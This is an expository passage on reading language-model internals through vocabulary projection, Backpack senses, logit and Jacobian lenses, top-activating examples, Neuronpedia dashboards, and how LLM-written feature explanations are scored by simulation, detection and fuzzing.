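Because of that division, a word with a positive score can still become less likely. "Tea" has a positive score, but at weight 1 its probability falls because "coffee" gains so much more. Geva and colleagues write that a positive score increases a word's probability and a negative score decreases it, which is strictly true only before the division. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the order of the list and the gaps between words are informative, but the sign of a score is not.

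The list also ranks words by how much *v* changes their logits, not by their final probabilities. If the rest of the model puts "rain" five logits ahead of "coffee", adding *v* at weight 1 still leaves "rain" three logits ahead, or about 20 times as likely.

### Lists from a trained Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues print the five highest-scoring vocabulary items for several senses of "science":

| Sense of "science" | Highest-scoring items |
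|---|---|
| 3 | fiction, fictional, Fiction, literacy, denial |
| 7 | replication, citation, Hubble, reprodu, Discovery |
| 8 | clones, experiments, mage, experiment, rats |
| 9 | religion, rology, hydra, religions, nec |
| 10 | settled, sett, settle, unsett, Sett |

The five items listed for a sense are rarely independent evidence of what it encodes. All the items for sense 10 are forms or fragments of one word, probably because those forms have similar rows in *E*, so a vector that promotes one promotes the rest. Sense 9 is harder to name, because a label such as "religion" would rest on the singular and plural of one noun and ignore the other three items.

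The same sense index in other words gives these lists:

| Sense | Word | Highest-scoring items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | pizza | cutter, tracker, iol, makers, maker |
| 3 | interest | rate, rates, groups, waivers, waiver |
| 7 | Apple | macOS, iCloud, Siri, iOS, tv |
| 7 | Obama | Dreams, Barack, Ob, Michelle, Jeremiah |
| 12 | quickly | quick, quickest, quick, quicker, fast |
| 12 | believe | belief, Belief, beliefs, believing, believe |
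| 14 | build | bridges, wall, lasting, ig, rapport |
| 14 | importance | maintaining, wellbeing, teamwork, plurality, upholding |

"Quick" appears twice because GPT-2's vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a leading space. Other odd entries make sense only alongside the word that the sense belongs to. "Iol" presumably continues "pizza" into "pizzaiolo", a pizza maker. "Maintaining" seldom directly follows "importance", but it often follows "importance of", and a Backpack can give this sense of "importance" a large weight when predicting the word after "of".

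Hewitt and colleagues coined the labels for these roles. They call sense 7 "proper noun associations", which suits "Apple" and "Obama". For "science", which is not a proper noun, the same sense promotes "Hubble" and "Discovery" but also "replication" and "citation", so the label may describe only what sense 7 does for names. Their label for sense 3, "next wordpiece", fits "science" much better, because the sense promotes "fiction" and "denial", which form the phrases "science fiction" and "science denial".

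### What the top of the list leaves out

Since only differences between scores matter, a vector can promote some words just by lowering the scores of others. In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a 2023 Stanford student project mentored by Hewitt, Chen and Kim therefore looked at the scores of the whole vocabulary. They drew a histogram of the scores for each sense of a word and marked where the members of a grammatical group, such as 50 plural nouns, fell. If the marks cluster away from the centre, the sense raises or lowers the scores of the group as a whole.

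For content words such as "sports" and "man", the histograms were bell-shaped. Function words such as "and" and "the" had several senses whose histograms were heavily skewed or had more than one peak. The marked groups tended to fall in the extra peaks and long tails, which Chen and Kim suggest correspond to grammatical categories.

Sense 5 of "the" is their clearest example. Eight of its ten lowest-scoring items are verb forms that go with plural subjects: "were" (twice), "have", "remain", "admit", "concede", "depict" and "demonstrate". Lowering these verbs has the same effect as raising their singular forms, but someone who read only the highest-scoring items would miss this. Sense 9 of "and" similarly lowers past-tense verbs such as "drew", "danced" and "nodded".

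"The" can carry information about number because the weight on its vector can differ between "the author" and "the authors", even though the vector itself is the same. Chen and Kim averaged the contextualisation weights over sentences of the form "the author laughs and smiles" and over their plural counterparts, and found that the two sets differed mainly at sense 5 of "the". When they ran singular sentences with the weights from plural ones, the model switched to the plural verb in all 20 pairs of this type. The reverse exchange produced the singular verb in 13 pairs. In plain subject-verb sentences, the first exchange worked in only 7 of 20 pairs and the reverse in only 1, so the subject's own senses must also matter.

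The bottom of the list suggested that sense 5 of "the" affects verb number, and Chen and Kim confirmed this by editing the vector. When they multiplied it by factors between −0.5 and 2, higher factors pushed the model towards singular verbs and lower factors pushed it towards plural verbs. The effect was strong in sentences like the one about the author and weaker in longer sentences.

They also use a score that avoids sorting the vocabulary altogether. If the question is why the model prefers a target word *t* to an alternative *f*, the contribution of sense ℓ of the word at position *j* is

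$$\alpha_{\ell i j}\,(e_t - e_f) \cdot C(x_j)_\ell$$

This contrastive score removes everything that raises both words equally. When "smile" was compared with "smiles" in "the authors laugh and smile", "the" had the largest scores, although the noun "authors" requires the plural verb. The score measures only what each sense vector adds, so it misses how "authors" affects the weights.

Some evidence suggests that the top of a value vector's list matters more than the bottom. Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 sentences through a 24-layer GPT-2 and examined the ten value vectors that contributed most at each layer. When a word rose to first place and stayed there, the highest score it received from the ten vectors averaged 8.5 and the lowest averaged −4.9. When a word lost first place, those averages were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean over the ten vectors was 0.1. Words seem to lose first place mainly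 because other words overtake them, not because value vectors push them down.

This pattern does not hold in the last two layers, where some vectors strongly lower the leading word's score. Geva and colleagues traced many of the extreme scores to small groups of vectors that make up 1.7% of the total. Some of these, in the upper layers, promote rare and generally unlikely tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that these vectors, whose lists look like noise, carry a finished prediction through to the output without changing the top-ranked words.

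### Why the list is approximate in a transformer

A Backpack's word lists are exact, but the lists for value vectors and SAE decoder vectors can be inaccurate in more than one way because those vectors are inside a transformer.

Normalisation is the easiest difficulty to handle. Just before applying the output matrix, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the residual stream from each of its numbers, divides by the standard deviation, and multiplies each number by a learned gain. The subtraction and the gains are linear, so a researcher can build them into *E* once for all texts. The division depends on the text, but it scales all of a vector's scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their order.

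Geva and colleagues left normalisation out of their main lists. To check how much this mattered, they compared the top 30 tokens of each value vector with the top 30 after normalising that vector on its own. Tokens on both lists made up 64.5% of the tokens on either, so the lists shared about 23 or 24 of their 30 tokens. Lists from random vectors had almost nothing in common with those of the value vectors, but this is a weak baseline because two unrelated directions should rarely share top words. The overlap is more useful because it shows that normalisation would change roughly one token in five.

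The sign of the activation can also matter. GPT-2's activation function allows negative values, and a value vector with a negative activation promotes the words at the bottom of its list instead of those at the top. Features of an SAE that uses ReLU do not have this problem because their activations are never negative.

Vocabulary projection measures only a vector's direct effect on the output. Its errors come mostly from ignoring the layers above the vector, which may strengthen the vector, cancel it or add something different in response. The further a vector is from the output, the more layers can change its effect, which is one reason to distrust word lists from early layers.

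### How often people find a pattern

Geva and colleagues tested whether people can make sense of these lists by showing them to graduate students in language processing. They used the smallest GPT-2 and a model they call WikiLM, a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer, 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, and showed the students the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each.

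The students looked for patterns that covered at least four of the 30 tokens. They classified each pattern as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. For WikiLM they could also choose "names", because much of its vocabulary consists of names. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average. For comparison, Geva and colleagues used ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, and the complete outputs of feed-forward layers, which are sums over all the value vectors in a layer.

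| Share of top tokens that fitted a pattern | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Complete layer outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Complete layer outputs, without patterns of stopwords | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Stopwords are very common words such as "the", and here also punctuation. Leaving out stopword patterns barely changes the result for value vectors, which falls to 36.7% in GPT-2 and stays the same in WikiLM, but it removes most of the patterns in the complete outputs. A complete output, which is a sum of value vectors, is thus harder to read than the individual vectors, which supports examining them one at a time.

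Random vectors encode nothing, but they still reached 16% and 22.7%, probably because similar words have similar rows in *E*, so almost any direction that raises one word also raises some of its neighbours. Part of the order in a word list therefore comes from the output matrix, not from the vector.

The type of pattern helps to separate the two. In WikiLM, the students found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random lists, so everything they matched there must have been names. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for value vectors and 4% for random ones. Subtracting these figures from the total coverage leaves about 12% in both cases. GPT-2's value vectors therefore seem to differ from random ones only in their semantic patterns, so a grammatical pattern in such a list is weak evidence that the vector encodes it.

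Geva and colleagues believe their figures underestimate how many vectors encode a concept, because the students saw isolated words, many of them rare or ambiguous, and some patterns require specialised knowledge. Their fully annotated example from WikiLM supports this. Of its 30 words, 24 concern position or direction, including "front", "rear", "aft" and "posterior". "Hind" belongs with them, but the annotator left it out, probably because the dictionary entry supplied with it described a spotted fish.

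In the same example, the annotator also made the opposite error, counting "Name", "surname" and "name" as a second pattern although the rules require at least four words. Four out of 30 is a low threshold, so a vector can count as expressing a concept even when most of its top words are unrelated to that concept. Even so, 63% of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern. The study also didn't test whether a vector with a readable list changes the model's text accordingly. Geva and colleagues examined that separately by turning up value vectors to reduce toxicity.

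### Correcting for the remaining layers

Researchers often apply vocabulary projection to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer instead of to a single vector, a method called the logit lens. The resulting list of words approximates what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. The method works well near the output but tends to give meaningless words in early layers, because it relies on a direction having the same meaning in every layer.

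The tuned lens replaces this assumption with a linear map for each layer, trained so that the projected result matches the model's final prediction. Patchscopes, a 2024 method, copies an internal vector into a second prompt, such as one that leads the model to repeat or describe a word. The model's own layers then turn the vector into text, without a trained map.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a different correction, the Jacobian lens. They work at Anthropic and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in a function's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*, and the output is the final residual stream at the same position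 or a later one, *t′*. The lens averages these matrices over all such pairs of positions in a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{texts}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right]$$

To read a vector *v* at layer ℓ, the researcher multiplies it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then by *E*, and sorts the vocabulary as before. If the later layers changed nothing, *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> would be the identity matrix and the result would be ordinary vocabulary projection.

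The correction can greatly change the order of a list. Suppose that the later layers in the example with "coffee" and "tea" swap the two numbers of every vector, so that *v* = (2, 1) reaches the output as (1, 2). "Tea" now scores 2, "coffee" and "law" score 1 each, and "rain" scores −3. Direct projection would have put "coffee" first and "law" last.

Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts to find what a vector generally makes the model more likely to write, rather than its effect in one particular text. But if a vector promotes a word only in combination with something rare, as the address unit in the earlier toy model promotes "idiot" only after "useless", most texts contribute nothing to the average and the effect almost disappears from *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>. The Jacobian also describes the effects of small changes, while a strongly active vector may make later layers behave differently.

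They report that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers the two lenses diverge, and only the Jacobian lens still gives interpretable words. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's lists are mostly noise too. They consider the tuned lens less useful than either. It is trained only to match the final prediction, so it tends to show the answer instead of an intermediate result that the model has computed but doesn't write down. They developed a competing method, but the difference in training objectives makes their judgment plausible.

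### Directions that a model can put into words

The Jacobian lens can also be used to go from a word to a vector. Each row of *EJ*<sub>ℓ</sub> is a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one vocabulary item, and adding it to the residual stream should, on average, make the model more likely to write that item now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors. They call the representations that combine a small number of them, usually up to 25, the J-space.

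In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model then wrote "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the part of the residual stream along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "Rugby" direction, the model wrote "Rugby". In trials across fourteen categories, similar replacements put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

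The definition nearly guarantees that result, since the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a more informative experiment. They recorded the residual stream after prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for other concepts to get one vector per concept. They split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder, then repeated the exchange with each part, scaled to equal size. Exchanging the J-lens part succeeded in 59% of trials, although that part made up only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. Exchanging the remainder succeeded in 5%, and in none when they prevented later layers from turning it back into J-lens directions.

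The directions can also affect what the model says later, not just its next word. In another test, the prompt told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. When the "lightning" direction was added to the user's message, the model named lightning only when it reached the point in its answer where the report was due.

At any layer, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of SAE features had decoder vectors aligned with it. The rest were mostly features for low-level syntax and bookkeeping. Even a word list corrected for later layers is therefore unlikely to name most features.

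Each J-lens vector belongs to a single token, so the method may not clearly show a concept whose name takes several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also found lists they could not interpret. They did not know whether the cause was noise, a concept with no one-token name, or content they had failed to recognise. They also do not know whether the early layers lack anything the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it there.

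A property can also affect the text a model writes without its name appearing in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, it used the past tense, but "past" was not among the top lens words at any position in the passage. When they instead asked when the passage's events took place, "past" did appear.

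## Reading a vector from the texts that use it

The words a vector promotes show what it adds to a prediction, but not when. To find out when, researchers run the model on a large corpus, record the vector's activation at every token and keep the passages where it is highest. They then look for something these top-activating examples share. For an SAE feature, the examples are evidence about the encoder and the word list is evidence about the decoder, so the two may suggest different labels.

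### Four feature pages

Researchers seldom have to run the corpus through the model themselves. Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, has a dashboard for each of millions of features. A typical dashboard shows the feature's top examples, a histogram of how strongly tokens activated it, the words at the top and bottom of its vocabulary projection, and its density, which is the share of tokens that activated it at all. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a language model wrote the labels on many dashboards after reading the top activations.

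| Feature | Labels | Most promoted items | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 17914 | "derogatory and offensive language"; "derogatory terms and insults" | who, extraord, spew, chick, kid | 0.308% |
| GPT-2, 8051 | "profanity and insults"; "negative opinions and mentions of dating platforms" | upid, ities, ity, furt, Tinder | 0.025% |
| GPT-2, 16645 | "words related to swearing or using profanity"; "variations of the word 'swear'" and related phrases | swear, swearing, oath, swore, sworn | 0.007% |
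| Gemma 2 9B, 20156 | "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code"; "dashboard" | five spellings of "dashboard" | 0.003% |

Feature 17914 comes from an SAE trained on activations halfway through the layers of GPT-2 small. The token it promotes most is "who", which makes sense if the feature is active on insults, because people write phrases like "idiots who" and then describe what those people did. "Extraord" is probably the start of "extraordinaire", which can also follow an insult. But "kid" and "dude", which are also among the ten most promoted tokens, are just informal words for people. Examples from the lower part of the activation histogram would help show whether the feature is specific to insults. If the weaker activations fall on words such as "guy" and "buddy", the feature represents informal references to people, and insults are only the ones that activate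 it most strongly.

Neuronpedia's page for feature 8051 has two very different labels, each written by a language model. The labels may differ because the feature's most promoted item, "upid", ends both "stupid" and "Cupid", as in the dating site OkCupid. The first label for feature 16645 mentions profanity, but Neuronpedia lists "oath", "sworn" and "vow" among the words the feature promotes. An engineer who scaled this feature down to reduce a model's profanity might mostly affect how it writes courtroom scenes.

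The "dashboard" feature is the easiest of the four to label, but even here one label adds "in code". Neuronpedia took the examples for this feature from the Pile, a large collection of texts that contains a lot of code, so the addition may describe the collection more than the feature. To help check this, users can enter a sentence about a car's dashboard on the page and see whether the feature responds. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the site offers this function because maximally activating examples can mislead.

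### Browsing a whole set of features

A Neuronpedia page on a single feature can't show whether the model has one feature for insults or forty, so the pages link to features with similar vectors. Users can also search 50 million vectors by the meaning of their labels, or enter a text to find the features that respond to it most.

Searching works only for people who already know what they are looking for, so Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built Concept Explorer, a map of features that people can browse. They took 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, and collected the 16 strongest examples of each from 1.7 million sentences. GPT-5 mini wrote a short explanation of each feature from its examples. Another model turned the explanations into vectors, and a layout program placed similar explanations near each other on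 a map with several levels. The top level shows a limited number of landmarks, and selecting one opens the features around it on the level below.

In the punctuation region, for example, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found features for sentence endings and, within a small group, a rare feature for dashes and list markers. A search for "punctuation" could easily have listed that feature below more common ones. Seeing neighbouring features together also helps readers judge how specific a feature is, because one labelled "insults" seems less distinctive if twenty others have nearly the same description.

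However, the map places features by the wording of their explanations, not by their vectors or activations, so it inherits every error in those explanations. In the prompt for GPT-5 mini, Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked the active token with double angle brackets, and several explanations describe the brackets as if they belonged to the text. One mentions tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and Marcílio-Jr and Eler report "placeholder markers" with these brackets as part of a cluster they found. That part of the map probably comes from their prompt. They also demonstrate the tool only through a case study, so it is unclear how much faster people find things with it.

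### One neuron in several corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how far top examples can depend on the corpus. BERT is a Google model that turns sentences into vectors and does not write text. Its last layer produces 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as the ramming of a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A label based on any one of these corpora would have seemed clear but would not have fit the other two.

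Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four corpora, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of the random sets. Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences along random directions in the same space, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top-ranked sentences. A random direction encodes nothing in particular, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top-ranked sentences is almost no evidence that the neuron encodes anything in particular. Word lists did better on this test. In the study by Geva and colleagues, about twice as many tokens fitted a pattern for real vectors as for random ones.

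Part of the explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from corpus to corpus. Sentences on similar subjects also lie close together, so the ten furthest sentences can come from one neighbourhood and share a subject even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances to their nearest neighbours. The overlap was higher for directions with a readable pattern, at 0.026 against 0.010, but both values are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1, so neighbourhoods may not explain everything. The annotators contributed too. One found patterns in 56% of the directions they examined, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per direction.

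Pooling the corpora before picking the top ten sentences would not solve the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared corpora in pairs, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other cases, a pooled list would contain sentences from only one corpus and hide the pattern in the other.

They had more success when they looked at the whole range of activations. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal parts, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one part to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend in a single corpus for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. The trend appeared in a single corpus for 23% to 30% of pairs and in all four corpora for 1.9%, which is far more than chance would produce in all four. So some directions in BERT have a stable meaning, but most of the regularities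 found in one corpus do not hold in all the others.

SAE training is meant to produce more specific units than these neurons, and the 2021 result does not show how often the labels of SAE units would change with the corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to one next token should also be less vulnerable to the illusion. As evidence, it reports that the top prompts in each of its sets came from at least two parts of the Pile, which is not many. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron peaked in only one kind of text.

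The choice of corpus remains a problem for today's dashboards. The GPT-2 pages use web text and the Gemma 2 page uses the Pile, whereas a page for a newer Gemma model on Neuronpedia uses conversations with chatbots. Two features may therefore have different labels only because their examples came from different corpora. An unsuitable corpus can also hide a pattern. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes dashboards for an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Ordinary Python files contain comments and names that this model had never seen, and the top examples made no sense until the developers removed or replaced those comments and names.

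### Sampling below the top

Even with a suitable corpus, the top examples cover very little of a feature's activity. Neuronpedia tested feature 17914 on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens. The feature was active on 0.308% of those tokens, or roughly 9,700. Twenty top examples would be 0.2% of that number.

Suppose that somebody checked 10,000 active tokens of an insult feature and found the following (the numbers are invented):

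| Activation | Tokens | Share that are insults | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 200 | 100% | 9 |
| 4 to 8 | 1,800 | 50% | 5 |
| Below 4 | 8,000 | 10% | 1 |

Every top example is an insult, but only 1,900 of the 10,000 tokens are, or 19%. A moderator who flagged every text that activated the feature would mostly flag harmless ones. Insults make up a larger share of what the feature contributes to the model, because its vector is added to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. They account for 7,100 of the total activation of 18,800, or 38%, which is still far below the 100% in the top examples.

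The remedy is to draw examples from every part of the range. To score explanations of SAE features, EleutherAI, a research group, takes active examples from each tenth of the activation distribution and adds twenty random texts on which the feature is inactive. The random texts reveal labels that are far too broad, but few of them will resemble an insult, so a stricter test of an insult feature needs near misses, such as angry complaints without abuse, news reports that quote a slur, and friendly banter. For feature 16645, the near misses would include a witness swearing to tell the truth and a string of curses that never uses the word "swear".

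Some vectors have meaningful negative activations as well as positive ones. This happens in the Python model, so Lin and colleagues show the strongest of each side by side. One neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for", and its strongest negative ones are on the function "sorted", which an ordinary list of top examples would have left out. A single label will also not fit if the positive or negative examples fall into several groups. *NeuronScope* (2026) proposes sorting a neuron's activations into clusters by meaning and refining the explanation against further activations.

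### Texts that a feature misses

Sampling the active range still leaves out texts that should have activated the feature but didn't. Even if all of a feature's examples are harmful requests, the feature may not respond to every harmful request. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its examples.

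They gave a language model 15 examples for each feature, ten from the top of its activation range and five from elsewhere in the range, and had it write ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated it. They left out any written label because a poor one would have produced unsuitable texts and made the feature look less sensitive than it was.

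The main test used an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain these failures. Human judges examined 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature and could not distinguish 79% of them from the real examples, compared with 83% for texts that had activated the feature.

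So about 6% of the features with good scores miss at least half of the texts they appear to cover. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that stopped activating on shortened examples. These exclusions removed 79% of features in SAEs of this size. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. One known cause is that a more specific feature activates instead of a general one on some texts. If a toxicity feature doesn't activate on a text, that is therefore weak evidence that the text is harmless.

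### Saliency in a Backpack

The closest thing to an activation in a Backpack is the contextualisation weight. A researcher could collect texts containing "science" and keep those in which its sense 3 receives the most weight. Chen and Kim found that the model often gives weight to sense 3 of the word just before the prediction, which agrees with Hewitt and colleagues' label "next wordpiece". But the preceding word tends to receive a large weight in general, so weights alone are a poor guide to what a sense does.

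Chen and Kim therefore multiply the weight by the sense's score for the word in question. The result is the sense's term in the word's logit, which they call its saliency. Their contrastive score is the saliency for the target word minus the saliency for an alternative, called the foil. After "The nurse came into the room. When", saliency for "she" tended to be highest for the last word, "When", which makes any pronoun likely. With "he" as the foil, the contrastive score was highest for "nurse". Adding up the contrastive scores over many such pairs shows which sense index carries the distinction. For gender, it was sense 10 in the Backpack with sixteen senses and sense 44 in one with sixty-four.

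Contrastive scores need careful reading. In "the authors laugh and smile", the largest scores belong to "the", especially its sense 5. Chen and Kim call "smile" the singular verb and "smiles" the plural, but "smile" is plural and "smiles" is singular. Sense 5 makes plural verbs less likely, so it favours "smiles" over the correct verb, "smile".

A simplified calculation shows how such a sense can still carry information about grammatical number. Suppose sense 5 of "the" scores "smiles" 8 points higher than "smile", and everything else in the sentence scores "smile" 1.5 points higher than "smiles". Suppose also that the model gives sense 5 a weight of 0.3 after a singular subject and 0.1 after a plural one.

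| Sentence | Weights taken from | Sense 5 of "the" | Everything else | Total for "smiles" over "smile" | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the author laughs and … | the same sentence | +2.4 | −1.5 | +0.9 | smiles |
| the authors laugh and … | the same sentence | +0.8 | −1.5 | −0.7 | smile |
| the author laughs and … | the plural sentence | +0.8 | −1.5 | −0.7 | smile |
| the authors laugh and … | the singular sentence | +2.4 | −1.5 | +0.9 | smiles |

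Sense 5 pushes towards "smiles" in every row, because a weight is never negative. The model still favors the correct verb in the plural sentence because the push is weaker there. A reader looking only for senses that support the correct verb would dismiss sense 5 in the plural sentence, even though its small weight is what distinguishes the two sentences.

### Moving weights between sentences

The last two rows of the calculation correspond to Chen and Kim's weight-transfer test, in which they ran one sentence with the weights from the other. They counted only pairs in which the model had originally chosen the right form. Plural weights changed the verb in every sentence like the one about the author, but had much less effect in other types of sentence. When the verb was in a subordinate clause, plural weights changed it in 31 of 240 cases and singular weights in 4. When the choice was between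 reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves", plural weights changed it in 1 in 10 cases and singular weights in 1 in 140. The example with "the" is therefore a special case, and a claim that function words carry number in a Backpack should specify the type of sentence. The model was also already better at plural sentences, and Chen and Kim suggest that a general preference for plural verbs could partly explain why plural weights had more effect.

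### Grouping words by the evidence for them

Saliency can also reveal distinctions that the sense vectors don't show. Chen and Kim took 500 Wikipedia sentences containing a target word such as "black" and used each of the 1,000 most frequent words in turn as the foil. For every foil, they recorded the contrastive score of each earlier word in each sentence, separately for each sense index. They then clustered the foils, which grouped words that the model used similar evidence to rule out.

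Clustering with the scores from sense 0 grouped "white" with "European", "German" and "American", while the scores from sense 1 grouped it with "short", "right" and "Red". Chen and Kim interpret the first as the racial meaning of "black" and the second as the colour. When they clustered the words' own sense vectors instead, both indices gave the same group, "black" and "white" with and without capitals. The new clusters are noisy, since the first also contains "been", "director" and "mother", and Chen and Kim show only a few selected examples.

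## Explanations written by language models and how they are scored

An SAE for the smallest GPT-2 can have 128,000 features, far more than people could label by reading examples, so researchers use language models to label them. A program collects texts that activate a feature, and a model called the explainer writes a short description of what the texts have in common. A second model uses only this description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations. It doesn't measure how well the description captures the feature's effect on the model's output.

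### Simulating a neuron token by token

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this pipeline at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 in both roles and explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. GPT-4 first read passages with the neuron's activations and wrote an explanation. It then simulated the neuron, which means that it used the explanation to guess an activation for every token of a passage. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is the guess for token *t* and *a<sub>t</sub>* the real activation, the score is their correlation:

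$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that guesses and activations rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

OpenAI's summary of the same title reports explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were "not very interesting". The vast majority scored poorly, but a low score is hard to interpret. The explanation may be bad, the simulation may be bad, or the neuron may respond to so many things that no short explanation would fit. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, so poor explanations were at least part of the problem.

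High scores can mislead too. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to write a capital letter or help it count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations in two ways. The first test treats an explanation as the claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. The second treats it as the claim that the neuron causally mediates the concept, so changing the neuron's activation should change how the model handles the concept. According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their explanations.

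EleutherAI finds that simulation, even as a measure of detection, favours recall over precision. Recall is the share of a feature's active tokens that a description covers, and precision is the share of the covered tokens on which the feature is active. In EleutherAI's example, a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad but has high recall, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow but has high precision.

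A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. For a rare feature that is simply on or off, the correlation is close to

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the test passages contain "stop" ten times and the feature is active on eight of them, five after "don't" and three after "won't". The broad description scores 0.89, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. The narrow one scores 0.79, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.625. In passages that activate the feature strongly, the feature will tend to be active on most instances of "stop", because these passages rarely contain the word's other uses. If the feature were active on only eight of every hundred instances, as might happen in ordinary text, the broad description would score 0.28.

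### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because it requires a guess for every token. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI wanted to label millions of features, so they used simpler questions in work presented at the ICML conference in 2025. In detection, the judge model reads the description and a whole text, and decides whether the text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens of the text are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones where the feature is active.

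The following table works out a detection score for the "stop" feature. It assumes a judge that applies every description without mistakes.

| Text | Feature active? | Judged by "the word 'stop'" | Judged by "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | Judged by "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| We don't stop here | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It won't stop raining | yes | yes | yes | no |
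| They won't stop asking | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *Random:* The soup needs salt | no | no | no | no |
| *Random:* Prices rose in May | no | no | no | no |
| *Random:* She plays the cello | no | no | no | no |
| *Random:* Our train was late | no | no | no | no |
| *Near miss:* The bus stop is closed | no | yes | no | no |
| *Near miss:* I want it to stop | no | yes | no | no |
| *Near miss:* Stop at the corner | no | yes | no | no |
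| *Near miss:* We made one stop | no | yes | no | no |
| **Score on active and random texts** | | **100%** | **100%** | **75%** |
| **Score on active texts and near misses** | | **50%** | **100%** | **75%** |

The broad description scores as well as the correct one, and better than the narrow one, when the inactive half consists of random texts, but it does no better than guessing when that half consists of near misses. EleutherAI draws its inactive examples at random, so a label that is much too general can still get a high detection score there.

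Fuzzing catches a different error, where a description fits the active texts but doesn't identify the active token. The description "pleas and complaints" might pass detection on the first four texts, but fuzzing would expose it because the description gives the judge no reason to expect activity on "stop" rather than on "please" or "raining". Fuzzing would not expose the description "the word 'stop'", which picks out the right token in every active text.

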